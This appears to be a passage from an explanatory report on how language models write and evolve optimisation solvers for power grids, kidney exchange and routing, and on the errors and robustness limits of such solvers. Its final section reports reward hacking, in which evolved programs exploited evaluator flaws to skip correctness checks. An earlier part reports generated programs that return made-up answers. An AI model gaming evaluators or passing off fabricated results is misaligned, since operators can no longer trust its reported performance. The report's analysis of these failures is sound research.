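Grid operators do not usually wait for a proven optimum. Eldridge, O'Neill and Hobbs, in *Near-Optimal Scheduling in Day-Ahead Markets*, describe the common practice. The software stops at a time limit, or as soon as it has proved that its best plan is close enough to the optimum. With $z$ for the plan's cost, $z_{LB}$ for the lower bound and $\alpha$ for the tolerance, a plan is close enough when

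$$z \le (1+\alpha)\, z_{LB}$$

For the three power stations in the first section, a lower bound of 3,500 and a tolerance of 0.1% would let the solver stop at any plan costing up to 3,503.50. According to *Near-Optimal Solutions for Day-Ahead Unit Commitment* (2024), operators often use tolerances of 0.1% or 0.001%, and the near-optimal plan they get is random.

This complicates claims that a new method "beats" an exact solver. In *A Multi-Stage Warm-Start Deep Learning Framework for Unit Commitment* (2026), the exact solver HiGHS sometimes found a cheaper plan when guided by a neural network than on its own, although the tolerance was 0.25% both times. *Learning to Fix* (2026) likewise notes that a rival method can reach a smaller gap than its exact benchmark, because the benchmark run stops before it reaches the optimum.

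Exact solvers also work with rounded numbers. By default, Gurobi accepts an on/off variable as a whole number if it is within 0.00001 of 0 or 1. In unit commitment, a station's output cannot exceed its capacity times its on/off variable, so an 80 MW station that is "off" at 0.00001 could still produce 0.0008 MW, which is harmless. But if a careless modeller wrote 1,000,000 MW in place of the capacity and relied on another constraint for the true limit, the station could produce 10 MW while the solver counted it as off and charged almost none of its start cost.

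So exact solvers don't deliver perfect answers either, but they normally report how large the remaining gap can be. If a grid spends 10 million dollars a day and the solver stops at a proven gap of 0.1%, a better plan could have saved at most about 10,000 dollars that day. A generated heuristic with an average gap of 1.5% in tests would waste about 150,000 dollars on a typical day, and the tests don't show how much it could waste on a bad day. The heuristic might also find a cheaper plan than the exact solver, as the generated solver did on the large job shops, but the operator cannot tell without a lower bound. An exact solver can supply a lower bound for a plan that another program found, as the section on checking answers explains.

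Exact solvers took over unit commitment because they provide such bounds and represent the constraints exactly, according to *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (2026). Even the fast new methods on that benchmark keep an exact solver. The competition winner predicts the on/off decisions, fixes those predicted with high confidence and leaves the rest to the solver. This made it about 21 times faster, with an average gap of 0.48%. Another method's raw predictions were feasible in 31.6% of cases. After a repair step and a run of the exact solver, all of its plans were feasible, and the median plan cost 0.07% more than the reference. Both methods use machine-learned predictions instead of generated code, but their figures give a fair idea of what a generated solver for the grid would have to beat.

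### How a 0.1% gap moves money

A gap of 0.1% is a small loss for the system as a whole, but the choice between two near-optimal plans can determine whether a single power station earns its owner anything that day.

The reason lies in how American wholesale markets set prices. The operator chooses a schedule and then calculates a price per MWh. Under the standard rule, it keeps the on/off decisions fixed and sets the price at the cost of getting slightly more power from the stations that are running. It pays all the running stations that price, plus an extra payment to any station whose costs the price does not cover. A station outside the schedule gets nothing. Replacing one station with another can also change the price for everybody else.

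Eldridge and colleagues illustrate the effect with 15 generators, five of each type:

| Type | Possible output | Cost per MWh |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 25 MW | $15 |
| 2 | 0 to 25 MW | $10 |
| 3 | 0 to 25 MW | $25 |

Demand is just above 225 MW for one hour. The cheapest plan runs all five type 2 generators at full output for 125 MW and four of the five type 1 generators for another 100 MW. A type 3 generator supplies the tiny remainder. The total cost is about 2,750 dollars. Any of the type 1 generators could be the one that stays off, so there are five optimal schedules.

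Type 3 would have to meet any small increase in demand, so the price is 25 dollars. Each type 1 generator that runs makes a profit of (25 − 15) × 25 = 250 dollars, and the one that stays off makes nothing. If the solver returns a different optimal schedule, one owner loses 250 dollars and another gains 250. Eldridge and colleagues measure the payment shift by adding up the absolute changes in every generator's profit and in what consumers gain or lose, which gives 500 dollars here. That is about 18% of the system's cost, even though the optimality gap is zero.

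They acknowledge that a small example with identical generators is bound to exaggerate the effect, so they also tested realistic systems. One group of test cases had 96 generators, and the other used data from PJM, the largest American grid operator, with about 1,000. They ran an exact solver until it proved an optimum or reached 1,000 seconds, and saved every schedule it found that was within 0.1% of optimal. This gave 164 schedules for the small system and 71 for the large one. Compared with the best schedule, payments under the standard rule shifted by an average of 10.1% of system cost in the small cases and 0.80% in the PJM cases. These average shifts were at least 100 times the optimality gap in the small cases and at least 8 times in the large ones. Most of the change in profit fell on a small number of generators.

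A smaller gap does not reliably mean a smaller shift in earnings. In *Economic Consequences of Alternative Solution Methods for Centralized Unit Commitment*, Sioshansi, O'Neill and Oren compared near-optimal schedules for 276 generators in New England. A schedule with a gap of 0.64% changed the earnings of 109 generators, and one with a gap of 0.53% changed the earnings of 112. They concluded that only a fully optimal solution would remove the problem, but the 15 generators show that it remains even then if several schedules are equally optimal.

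Eldridge and colleagues reply that the pricing rule causes most of the problem. Their preferred rule lets the on/off variables take fractional values, but only when calculating the price. In the example, a small amount of extra power would then come from a fraction of a type 1 generator, so the price would be 15 dollars. Type 1 generators would make no profit whether they ran or not, so their owners would have no reason to care which one stayed off. In the realistic tests, this rule reduced the average shift to 0.12% of system cost in the small cases and 0.01% in the PJM cases.

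The rule works because the price no longer depends on which schedule the solver happened to find. They also prove a limit on the payment shift $\Delta$ for any feasible schedule:

$$\Delta \le 2\,(z - z_{LB}) + 4\,(z - z_P)$$

where $z_P$ is the cost in the pricing problem with fractional decisions. In the small test cases $z$ was on average 0.28% above $z_P$. With a gap of 0.1%, the formula allows a shift of about 1.3% of system cost, and the actual shifts were at most about a tenth of the limit.

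The proof doesn't depend on how the operator found the schedule, so it would also cover any feasible schedule from a generated solver. But the limit grows with the gap. If the schedule were 1.5% above the lower bound instead of 0.1%, the same formula would allow a shift of nearly 10%. Better pricing therefore makes small gaps much less harmful, but it doesn't make a large or unknown gap safe.

Operators may also have to explain to an owner why their generator stayed off. A generated rule that breaks ties by position in a list could leave out the same generator every day. An exact solver might do the same, but its operator can at least show that no other plan would have been more than 0.1% cheaper.

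### When the gap is counted in patients

In kidney exchange, patients who have a willing but incompatible donor swap donors with each other. The problem is to choose swaps that do not overlap and give as many patients as possible a transplant. The gap is the number of additional patients who would have received a transplant under an optimal solution.

Suppose four patients, A to D, have each joined a kidney exchange with a donor. The possible swaps are A with B, B with C, and C with D. A heuristic might start by swapping B with C because they are the best medical match. No other swap is then possible, so only two patients get a kidney. The optimum is to swap A with B and C with D, which gives all four patients a kidney. In a programme where 400 transplants are possible, falling 1% short of the optimum would leave four patients without a kidney they could have had.

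Researchers have developed exact methods for kidney exchange. *Operational research approaches and mathematical models for kidney exchange* (2025) cites one for long chains of transplants. An exact solver can prove that no other selection of swaps would serve more patients. An exchange programme that used a generated heuristic instead could not normally tell a patient whether a better plan had existed.

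More than one plan can be optimal, as with the 15 generators. If D drops out, the programme can swap A with B or B with C. Both plans give two patients a kidney, but the first leaves out C and the second leaves out A. The programme can break the tie by writing a priority, such as waiting time, into the specification. Otherwise the outcome may depend on the order in which the solver reads the data.

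## What errors do language models make when they write solvers?

Language models make mistakes most often when they turn a problem description into constraints. They leave out a constraint or misunderstand what a number in the data means, and the program then solves a slightly different problem without any sign of an error. A model that also writes the search algorithm can make mistakes in that too, and asking for a fast program sometimes makes the errors worse.

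The most detailed evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.3-Codex, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, all of which now have successors, on 100 problems. Any valid answer was enough for 58 of the problems, and the other 42 required the best one. For each problem, each model wrote a full Python program and two formulations for OR-Tools, one through Python and one in MiniZinc. The models wrote all three under a plain prompt for a correct solver, and again under a prompt for one that was also efficient.

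Each program had to run on a small instance and then finish a harder one within 30 seconds. If it failed, the model was given the error and tried again, for up to four rounds. Neither test checked whether the answer was right. The researchers checked this afterwards by running the programs with a limit of 256 seconds per instance and comparing the answers with those of a reference solver. They built 4,577 instances, but the results cover only the 2,565 that the reference solver could settle within its own time limit.

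### How often a returned answer is wrong

Wang and colleagues measure fidelity, the share of returned answers that pass the reference check:

$$\text{fidelity} = \frac{\text{answers that pass the reference check}}{\text{answers returned in the required format}}$$

Each cell in the table gives the percentage of instances solved correctly, followed by the fidelity, which is the percentage of returned answers that are correct. For example, if a program returns answers to 80 of 100 instances and 60 of those answers are correct, it has solved 60% of the instances and its fidelity is 75%.

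| What the model wrote | Prompt | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole program in Python | Plain | 29.1 / 60.9 | 63.4 / 81.2 | 60.6 / 85.6 |
| Whole program in Python | Efficient | 29.5 / 51.9 | 63.0 / 80.7 | 64.0 / 84.1 |
| Statement for OR-Tools | Plain | 43.9 / 83.9 | 70.2 / 89.3 | 71.6 / 87.8 |
| Statement for OR-Tools | Efficient | 36.5 / 67.8 | 71.1 / 88.7 | 72.2 / 88.7 |
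| Statement in MiniZinc | Plain | 30.0 / 88.8 | 52.2 / 92.4 | 54.4 / 92.5 |
| Statement in MiniZinc | Efficient | 26.9 / 83.3 | 54.1 / 90.6 | 50.8 / 89.1 |

Fidelity ranged from 51.9% to 92.5%. For every model and both prompts, it was lowest when the model wrote the search itself. A hand-written search can return anything in the right format, whereas OR-Tools returns only answers that satisfy the constraints it is given, so its answers are wrong only if the model stated the problem incorrectly. MiniZinc also rejects some incorrect problem statements before the search begins, which helps explain its high fidelity, but the MiniZinc solvers returned far fewer answers overall.

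For an operator, fidelity may matter more than the share of instances solved. A missing answer is obvious, so a fallback can take over, but a wrong answer in the right format could go straight into use.

On the 42 optimisation problems, the reference check passed an answer only if it was optimal, so a plan 1% worse than the optimum counted as wrong. This strictness explains little of the result. Under the plain prompt, GPT-5.3-Codex's Python programs returned 377 wrong answers, of which only 55 were valid but suboptimal. A more serious limitation is that the results leave out every instance the reference solver could not settle in time. Generated programs have done best against exact solvers on large instances of that kind.

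### Four ways to misread a problem

About one in ten answers from the two stronger models was wrong, even when OR-Tools did the search. Wang and colleagues examined 750 wrong answers from the OR-Tools programs written under the plain prompt and traced every one to a mistake in translating the description into a formal statement.

Dropped constraints accounted for 38% of the errors. The problem descriptions list between 4 and 10 constraints, some of them in the middle of a paragraph, and a model may encode only seven of nine. OR-Tools then solves the seven-constraint problem and reports an optimal answer. The code runs without an error, so the model gets no signal to try again.

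Another 36% came from output that didn't match the format the checker required. In the kidney exchange problem, the answer lists, for each patient-donor pair, the next pair in a cycle of swaps. All three models entered a pair's own number if it took no part, and the checker rejected this even though the swaps may have been valid. These errors are partly due to the problem description, since descriptions seldom state such conventions and a human programmer could have guessed wrong too. Such a mismatch would still be a fault in service, because the software that receives the plan also requires a specific format.

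In 16% of cases, the model recalled a similar, better-known problem. For example, in the travelling purchaser problem, a buyer must purchase a list of goods as cheaply as possible, counting travel costs, and may skip towns. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 both required a tour through every town, as in the travelling salesman problem.

The remaining 10% came from misread marker values. In one routing puzzle, a fuel cost of 0 meant that a move was free, but GPT-5.3-Codex treated it as a missing road. The same error could occur with grid data, for instance if a limit of 0 on a transmission line means "no limit" in one file and "out of service" in another.

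These percentages are rough, because the 750 answers come from only 12 problems and one misreading can spoil dozens of instances of the same problem. All the misread markers come from two problems. The study is more informative about how often different models fail together. On a puzzle about placing coins on a grid, each of the three models produced 25 wrong answers. Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence of a correct solver than it might seem.

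*Opti-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4, on business problems. These models too were better at turning their own formulations into code than at getting the formulations right.

Newer models still omit constraints, including in power grid problems. *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of 180 tasks drawn mainly from operations research journals, includes a unit commitment problem in which every generating unit starts switched off. A unit can produce only a limited amount in the period when it starts up. Qwen3.8-Max, released in August 2026, applied this limit to units that started in later periods of the plan but not to those that started in the first. In its plan for a small test instance, production reached 166.88 where the limit was 140. Claude Fable 5 included the missing constraint. This mistake is easy to make and to overlook, and an operator who plans one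 day at a time could encounter it at the start of every plan.

### Errors in the search itself

The full Python programs contained the same misreadings, and many also had faults in the search. Some returned a made-up answer when they had no options left to try.

In one problem, squares of given sizes must fit inside a larger square without overlapping. On large instances, GPT-5.3-Codex's program put every square in the same corner without searching for a solution. DeepSeek-V3.2's program for a chess problem made 20 random attempts and then returned a simple path across the board, with the code comment "hope for the best". A checker would immediately reject both answers, but software that tested only their format would accept them.

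Wang and colleagues estimate that such search errors caused about 63% of the wrong answers from GPT-5.3-Codex's Python programs and 29% of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Gemini's programs returned nothing more often than GPT-5.3-Codex's when they were stuck. The estimate assumes that search errors caused the failure whenever a model failed on a problem in Python but not with OR-Tools.

### Six faults that came with asking for speed

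Wang and colleagues found six recurring faults in the programs written with the efficiency prompt, which suggested standard techniques such as tighter bounds and extra constraints that help the solver rule out cases. The table shows how often each fault appeared among programs of the relevant type and gives one example of how it affected the percentage of instances solved correctly.

| Fault | Type of program | How often | Example |
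|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a bound without proving it | OR-Tools | 13.5% | Printing templates: 100% to 43% |
| Rewrites constraints in a form the solver handles less well | OR-Tools | 4.0% | Chess puzzle: ran out of time |
| Works out a candidate answer and feeds it to the solver | OR-Tools | 19.5% | Knight's tour: 7% to 57% |
| Replaces a complete search with one that can miss answers | Python | 16.2% | Number square: 83% to 9% |
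| Assumes the optimum is known and stops optimising | MiniZinc | 0.7% | Bus drivers: 75% to 8% |
| Piles on redundant constraints | MiniZinc | 29.1% | Path puzzle: 100% to 0% |

These patterns did not always do harm. A program can safely offer a candidate answer as a hint, because the solver can ignore it, but forcing the solver to keep a wrong candidate rules out the correct answer. The knight's tour program forced the solver to keep its candidates, but they were valid tours, so it solved far more instances than before. Redundant constraints improved results on about as many problems as they worsened. In the path puzzle, they expanded a 40-line statement to 156 lines, too many for OR-Tools to load in time on four of the six instances.

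The bus driver problem asks for the smallest number of shifts that covers all the work. The data included a lower bound on that number, and GPT-5.3-Codex treated the bound as the answer. Whenever the work needed more shifts than the bound, the program searched for a plan that could not exist. This fault is the rarest in the table, but the two programs with it lost an average of 33 percentage points of correctness.

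The three power stations from the first section show how an unproved bound does its damage. At 100 MW the cheapest plan runs two units. A model that is trying to save time might notice this and add the constraint

$$u_A + u_B + u_C \le 2$$

with a comment that running all three units is never optimal. Up to 140 MW the comment is true. One or two units can always meet the demand, and a third only adds cost, so every test in that range returns the optimum. But A and B, the largest pair, cannot produce more than 140 MW. Above that, and up to the full capacity of 190 MW, every feasible schedule runs all three units, and the new constraint forbids it.

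At 150 MW the true optimum is 80 MW from A, 60 from B and 10 from C, at a cost of 5,300. The exact solver would instead prove that no feasible plan exists. An operator who trusted that proof might cut off customers unnecessarily. Measuring fidelity would not reveal the fault either, because the solver returns no answer to check.

The efficiency prompt brought little benefit to offset these risks. The median speed-up was at most 12%. Of the instances that the Python and OR-Tools programs solved correctly under both prompts, 40% to 63% ran slower under the efficiency prompt. The share of instances solved by the two stronger models changed by less than four percentage points in either direction. DeepSeek-V3.2 declined the most, and its fidelity on OR-Tools fell from 83.9% to 67.8%.

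### Results on newer models

*FrontierOR* tested twelve models, including several from the summer of 2026. Each model read a plain-language description and wrote a complete program, which could use Gurobi. The programs had an hour per instance, and the large instances of the median task had about 40,000 variables.

Claude Fable 5 did best. Its programs ran without crashing on 99% of the tasks but returned a feasible answer on only 69% of the large instances. On 39%, they came within 1% of the reference cost and took no longer than Gurobi. GPT-5.6-Sol's programs returned feasible answers on 34% of the instances. The failures include programs that ran out of time or did not pass a preliminary test, so the failure rate does not measure how often programs gave wrong answers and cannot be compared with fidelity.

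Across the twelve models, the most common errors were wrong or missing constraints and output mismatches. For Claude Fable 5, ordinary programming mistakes were the largest group, at 32%. Another experiment suggests that misreading the description is only part of the difficulty on large problems. For 50 of the tasks, five of the models received the full mathematical formulation along with the description, which should have helped a great deal if misreading were the main obstacle. Instead, the average share of feasible answers fell from 49% to 46%, although Claude Fable 5 improved from 62% to 68%.

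Models do better when they only have to state the problem. *Right Answers, Costly Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on writing Gurobi programs for 561 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 91% right and GPT-5.5 got 80%. Across all the models, Gurobi reported an optimal answer 4,602 times, but 338 of those answers (7%) had the wrong cost.

*Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (Li and Hai, 2026) points out that a wrong model can return the right cost by accident, so the true number of faulty programs may be higher. In the example with the three power stations, a program that left out C's 50 MW limit would still find the optimum of 3,500 at 100 MW.

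### Should the model leave the search to an established solver?

Wang and colleagues advise using the language model mainly to state the variables, constraints and objective, and leaving the search to an established solver. Their results support this advice, since for all three models the OR-Tools programs solved the most instances and gave more reliable answers than the Python programs. If the model adds a shortcut to the search, they recommend checking it separately before use.

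Following this advice can still produce slow programs, though, because a correct statement of a problem can take a long time to solve. Li and colleagues compared each correct program with an expert's version of the same task. For every model, most of the programs took longer than the expert's, and total solving time was 1.5 to 2 times as long. On a problem about moving departments between cities, GPT-5.5's program took about 178 times as long as the expert's to reach the same optimum. A grid operator who needs a plan within 15 minutes could not use a program that slow, even if it was correct.

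Code evolution has also produced much larger gains than the efficiency prompt did, as Semmelrock and colleagues' programs showed. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes an agent that rewrote SAT solvers, which decide whether a logical formula can be true. The agent started from five solvers entered in a 2024 competition, and its versions outperformed the winners of the 2025 competition.

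Wang and colleagues say that they did not test such loops and that their warning concerns programs written in one attempt with a few repairs. The difference in feedback probably matters a great deal. Their models received feedback on crashes and timeouts but not on wrong answers, so a program with a false bound could pass every test. Both evolution projects checked correctness throughout, so a candidate that returned wrong answers could not score well.

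*FrontierOR* provides a more direct comparison by using three evolution systems, including OpenEvolve, to improve programs for the 50 hardest tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol proposed the changes, and the systems received the constraint violations that a checker found. After 20 candidates per task, the share of feasible answers on instances not used during evolution had risen from 65% to between 89% and 96%. The share that also matched Gurobi on solution quality and time rose from 51% to between 76% and 78%, though it fell on 7 to 10 of the tasks. A loop with a good checker thus removes many of the errors left by a single attempt, but this depends on someone writing the checker correctly.

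A compromise is to evolve the problem statement and leave the search to the solver. *LLM-Guided Evolutionary Search for Constraint Model Reformulation to Improve Solver Efficiency* (Michailidis, Tsouros and colleagues, 2026) starts from a user's correct but slow statement. The language model proposes faster versions, which may use different variables or extra constraints. OR-Tools solves each version, and the system checks the answer against every constraint in the user's original statement. On eight standard problems, the method found versions that were substantially faster on new instances.

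This check would catch the false limit of two running units only if the training or validation instances included a demand above 140 MW. It also depends on the original statement being right (a later section covers ways to validate a specification). All eight problems required only a valid answer, so the study does not show whether the method would preserve the optimum in a problem such as unit commitment.

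### Choosing among several generated solvers

An engineer can generate many solvers and pick the best instead of trying to repair one, but the best is hard to identify without a reference solver. *OptiHive* (Bouscary and Amin, 2026) proposes a statistical way to identify it. A language model uses the problem description to separately write solvers, instances, and tests that judge whether an answer is valid. Any solver, instance or test may be faulty.

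The system runs every solver on every instance and applies every test to the answers. It removes the components that crash or produce unreadable output, keeping as many of the others as it can. It then estimates which answers are probably valid and how often each solver is wrong, starting from the assumption that tests rarely reject a valid answer. Each estimate helps refine the other, so the system alternates between them until both stop changing.

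Finally, it gives each solver a score, where lower is better. If every instance has a feasible answer and the solver always returns something, the score is

$$\gamma Z + (1-\gamma)P$$

where $\gamma$ is the estimated share of the solver's answers that are valid, $Z$ is their average cost and $P$ is the penalty for an invalid answer. By default, $P$ is ten times the largest cost that any solver reported. Suppose that the largest cost is 5,000, so $P$ is 50,000. A solver whose answers are always valid and cost 3,600 on average scores 3,600. One that averages 3,500 but returns an invalid answer 5% of the time scores 5,825, so the system prefers the more expensive, reliable solver.

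In the hardest routing task, vehicles from several depots had to drive around obstacles. A single program from OpenAI's o3, now an old model, was optimal 5% of the time. Using 50 instances and 50 tests to choose from 50 programs raised this to 92%, and the share of solvers whose answers were all feasible rose from 35% to almost 100%.

The method can only choose among programs the model has already written, and it works less well when good tests are hard to write. In a task about keeping moving clients within range of transmitters, it raised the share of optimal solutions from 3% to 64%. Always choosing the best of the same programs would have raised it to 78%. When a weaker model wrote the tests, the method reached only 20%.

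Bouscary and Amin also found that on hard problems most solvers may agree on a wrong answer, which makes the few correct solvers look like outliers. Adding more solvers can then make the choice worse. The misreadings that Wang and colleagues found would be particularly hard to detect this way. If a sentence in the description leads most solvers to omit a constraint, the tests may omit it too, since the same model usually writes the solvers and the tests from the same description.

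## Why can a solver pass its tests and still fail in service?

A generated solver can pass its tests and still fail because tests usually measure average performance on a sample of instances, whereas safety depends on the worst input the solver may receive. Conditions in service may differ from the sample, and code evolution may have rewarded the solver for exploiting a flaw in the evaluator. Even without these problems, a clean test record is weak evidence about failures that happen once in many thousands of runs. A solver can fail in these ways without a coding fault of the kind described in the previous section, because a correctly implemented rule can still work badly on some inputs.

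### Average score and worst case

Let $L(h,s)$ be the loss when program $h$ solves instance $s$, meaning the extra cost of its answer plus a penalty if the answer is infeasible. Given $m$ training instances, code evolution typically looks for the program that achieves

$$\min_h \; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} L(h,s_i)$$

An operator who cares about safety would prefer

$$\min_h \; \max_{s \in S} L(h,s)$$

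where $S$ contains every permitted input, including those that nobody thought to test.

The two objectives can favour different programs. Suppose one program always finds a plan that costs 100. Another finds plans that cost 99 but returns an infeasible answer once in a thousand instances, and the evaluator scores each infeasible answer as 1,000. The second program averages 99.9, so the loop selects it. With 25 training instances, there is only about a 2.5% chance that the failure occurs during training at all.

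Large losses can also hide in a narrow range of inputs. The start-cost heuristic for the three power station units in the first section is an example. Its extra cost depends on the demand in a way that would be hard to guess from a few tests:

| Demand | Cost of the heuristic's plan | Optimal cost | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 MW | 2,600 | 1,800 | 800 |
| 80 MW | 3,200 | 2,600 | 600 |
| 100 MW | 4,200 | 3,500 | 700 |
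| 110 MW | 4,700 | 3,800 | 900 |
| 111 MW | 4,130 | 3,830 | 300 |
| 150 MW | 5,300 | 5,300 | 0 |

At 110 MW, units B and C can just cover the demand, so the heuristic leaves A off and runs the expensive unit C at full output. At 111 MW, it has to start A, and its plan costs 570 less. Over all demands from 10 to 190 MW, the extra cost averages about 284, less than a third of the maximum. It exceeds 800 only between 105 and 110 MW, and ten tests at random demands would have about a three in four chance of missing that range.

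### Unfamiliar instances

Evolved heuristics can lose their advantage when the instances change. Liu, Figalli and colleagues (2026) tested this on bin packing in *RAISE*, using several code evolution systems, including EoH and ReEvo, two 2024 successors to FunSearch. These two trained on five instances whose item sizes all followed the same type of distribution. The researchers then tested the resulting heuristics on five other distributions.

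The table shows waste, the percentage of bins used beyond a lower bound, for 5,000 items and bins of capacity 200. FunSearch started from Best Fit, the textbook rule. The last row shows the researchers' own method at its best setting.

| Rule | Uniform | Normal | Lognormal | Exponential | Triangular | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best Fit | 1.7 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| EoH | 5.2 | 6.3 | 1.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
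| ReEvo | 5.5 | 6.5 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| RAISE | 2.0 | 2.9 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

On average, the EoH rule wasted about 2.5 times as much as Best Fit, which needs no training, and the ReEvo rule wasted nearly twice as much. But both beat Best Fit on the lognormal distribution, so an engineer who tested them only on that distribution would have concluded that they generalise well.

Evolved rules are not always fragile. In a test of assigning jobs to machines as they arrive one at a time, EoH's rule was trained on one distribution of processing times but finished the work sooner than the classic rules across five distributions. With 10 machines, the best classic rule took about 10% longer. However, a good result on one problem doesn't show how well a rule for another problem will handle change.

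Size can matter as much as distribution. One of the rules that Çetinkaya and colleagues evolved on 25-job schedules did worse than its own starting rule at 500 jobs. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-Driven Heuristic Design*, likewise found that evolved travelling salesman programs deteriorated when the number of cities or their clustering changed. Their remedy is to sort the training instances into ten groups by features such as size and spacing, and keep the best programs for each group. A new instance then goes to a program from the most similar group. This helps with variety that the training data already contains. But some group is always the most similar, even if the new instance resembles none of them, so the method needs a separate test for unfamiliar inputs. (A later section covers how to detect them in operation.)

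### Adding hard instances during evolution

RAISE aims to make evolved rules more robust by testing them on hard instances as they evolve. Every five generations, it searches for item sizes on which the current best rule wastes the most space. This search uses no language model. It mixes nine standard distributions, such as "mostly small items" or "two peaks", and improves a population of eight mixtures over four rounds. The system then adds the hardest instance to the evaluation set and rescores every rule in the pool, so a rule that relied on the old item sizes drops in the ranking.

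The search has to stay near the training data. If $s_i$ is a training instance and $d$ measures the average difference between two instances' features, the objective is

$$\min_h \; \max_{s'} L(h,s') \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(s',s_i) \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for some } i$$

When a candidate is farther away than $\varepsilon$, the system moves it back to that distance. A small $\varepsilon$ gives almost ordinary code evolution, while a large one can worsen the rule's everyday performance in order to handle cases that will never occur.

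Searching for hard instances reduced average waste over all 60 bin-packing test sets from 3.60% to 1.95%. Best Fit averages about 2.1% on the same sets, so most of the reduction only made up for the fact that evolution without the search had produced solvers worse than Best Fit. The result also depends on $\varepsilon$. Of the four values tested in the setting shown in the table, only two beat Best Fit, and the worst produced 2.9% waste. An operator would have to choose $\varepsilon$ before seeing the unfamiliar instances.

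It is unclear how much the distance limit contributes. Removing the step that pulls candidates back raised waste to 5.96%, which is worse than using no search. But a version without the distance limit had 2.01% waste, almost as good as the full method.

According to the paper's abstract, existing methods degrade by up to 19 times when the distribution changes. That figure compares EoH's 5.3% waste with RAISE's 0.27% on the exponential distribution, not one rule's waste before and after the change. Best Fit scored 0.30% on that distribution without any training.

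RAISE also does not guarantee anything about the worst case. Liu and colleagues found that selecting rules by their single worst result made evolution unstable, so their system optimises the average result over the enlarged, harder set of instances.

*MOSAIC* (Gungordu, Xiong and Fekri, 2026) extends the idea by evolving the instances and the heuristics together. It divides possible instances into cells by features such as how the distances between cities vary, and keeps a specialist heuristic for each cell it has reached. It searches for instances on which one heuristic does much better than another. Those instances fill new cells and show the language model where each heuristic is weak.

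In travelling salesman tests with 200 cities, three MOSAIC heuristics together had an average optimality gap of 12.2%, compared with 15.2% for the best rival set of three. These figures use the best of the three answers to each instance, which an operator can also get by running all three. But a low average doesn't limit how large the gap can be on a single instance. In tests with 50 cities, MOSAIC's instance generator reached only about a third of the cells, each of which represents a combination of instance features. Some of the remaining cells are impossible to fill because no instance has that combination, but nobody knows how many of the others contain instances that would defeat every heuristic in the set.

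### Searching for the worst input

Engineers can also search for the input that makes a given heuristic perform worst. Microsoft's traffic heuristic, for example, sends small demands along their shortest paths and optimises only the rest. Suppose sites P, Q and R lie in a line, joined by links that can each carry 100 units, and a longer detour from P to R can carry 50. The network has to carry 100 units from P to Q, 100 from Q to R, and 50 from P to R. If the heuristic treats 50 as small, it sends that demand through Q, which uses half the capacity of both links and limits the total carried to 150 units. The optimal solution sends the small demand along the detour and carries all 250.

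If the demand from P to R were 51 units instead, the heuristic would no longer treat it as small. It would optimise everything and carry 250 units, so a test at 51 would reveal nothing.

For three power stations, an engineer can simply try every demand. A network of 20 sites can have 380 separate demands, one for each ordered pair of sites, and ten possible values for each would give $10^{380}$ traffic patterns. Analysers such as MetaOpt therefore treat the search for a bad input as an optimisation problem:

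$$\max_{d} \; \big[\mathrm{OPT}(d) - H(d)\big]$$

Here $d$ is the list of demands, $\mathrm{OPT}(d)$ is the most traffic any routing could carry, and $H(d)$ is the traffic the heuristic carries.

The analyser needs one mathematical model of the optimum and another of the heuristic, both with the demands left as unknowns. Each model contains its own optimisation problem. Engineers usually replace each problem with conditions that only its best routing satisfies, so that an exact solver can choose the demands and both routings at once. If the solver finishes, its answer is a proven limit on the gap between the heuristic and the optimum for that network and range of demands. If it stops early, it may still have found a traffic pattern that does serious damage. However, the limit applies to the model of the heuristic, and the code may differ from the model.

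This approach scales poorly because the analyser has to solve a much harder problem than the heuristic does. The demands, which are fixed numbers for the heuristic, become unknowns, and every decision the heuristic makes, such as whether a demand is small, adds an on/off variable. A network of 20 sites can have 380 demands, while one of 196 sites can have 38,220. Karimi and colleagues consider the slowness acceptable for studying one heuristic offline, but a serious obstacle in a loop that has to evaluate many heuristics.

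Their own system, Robusta, works around this by analysing only the starting heuristic. MetaOpt and a related tool, XPlain, find regions of the input space where that heuristic does badly and identify how its decisions differ from those of the optimal routing. A language model turns these differences into suggestions, and a FunSearch-style loop evolves a specialist heuristic for each region. In one region, where a few large demands shared crowded links with many small ones, the specialist reversed Microsoft's order and gave capacity to the large demands first. In service, the operator could inspect the traffic to choose a specialist, or run all of them and keep the best answer.

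Karimi and colleagues tested the resulting heuristics on 1,500 held-out inputs for a 20-site network. Ordinary FunSearch reduced the worst gap to 14% of the starting heuristic's, and Robusta reduced it to 0.5%. The average gap also fell and running time stayed about the same, so improving the worst case did not harm ordinary performance, at least on this problem.

"Worst" here means the worst of 1,500 samples. A new heuristic may have weak spots where the starting heuristic had none, and Robusta did not search for them. The analysers need a mathematical model of each heuristic, and the language models that Karimi and colleagues tried could not write one reliably. Their experiments used o4-mini, so current language models may well do better. A short rule, such as the four-term formula in Google's data centres, would also be much easier to model by hand than a program of several hundred lines.

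Results on a larger network were less impressive. A heuristic evolved on a smaller network, then applied unchanged to one with 196 sites, lowered the worst known gap from 46% to 27%. That is an improvement, but even with the 28-fold gain elsewhere, an operator could hardly accept losing a quarter of the traffic.

### Programs that exploit the evaluator

A program can also score well without solving the problem properly by exploiting a flaw in the simulator or the scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, the penalty for unmet demand may be too small, as in the first section. This can happen without any intent, because the loop keeps whatever scores best. Once a candidate exploits a flaw in a way that raises its score, the exploit tends to survive.

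Sakana AI, a Japanese company, disclosed such a case in February 2025. Its system evolved low-level code for graphics chips and found a memory flaw in the evaluator that let some programs avoid the correctness check. An outside user who tested the published code helped to uncover the problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, the study of AlphaEvolve's search mode, describes a subtler form, in which the system could exploit an evaluator that tested a condition only at selected points when it had to hold everywhere. A grid simulator that checks a power station's output only at the end of each hour would have the same weakness.

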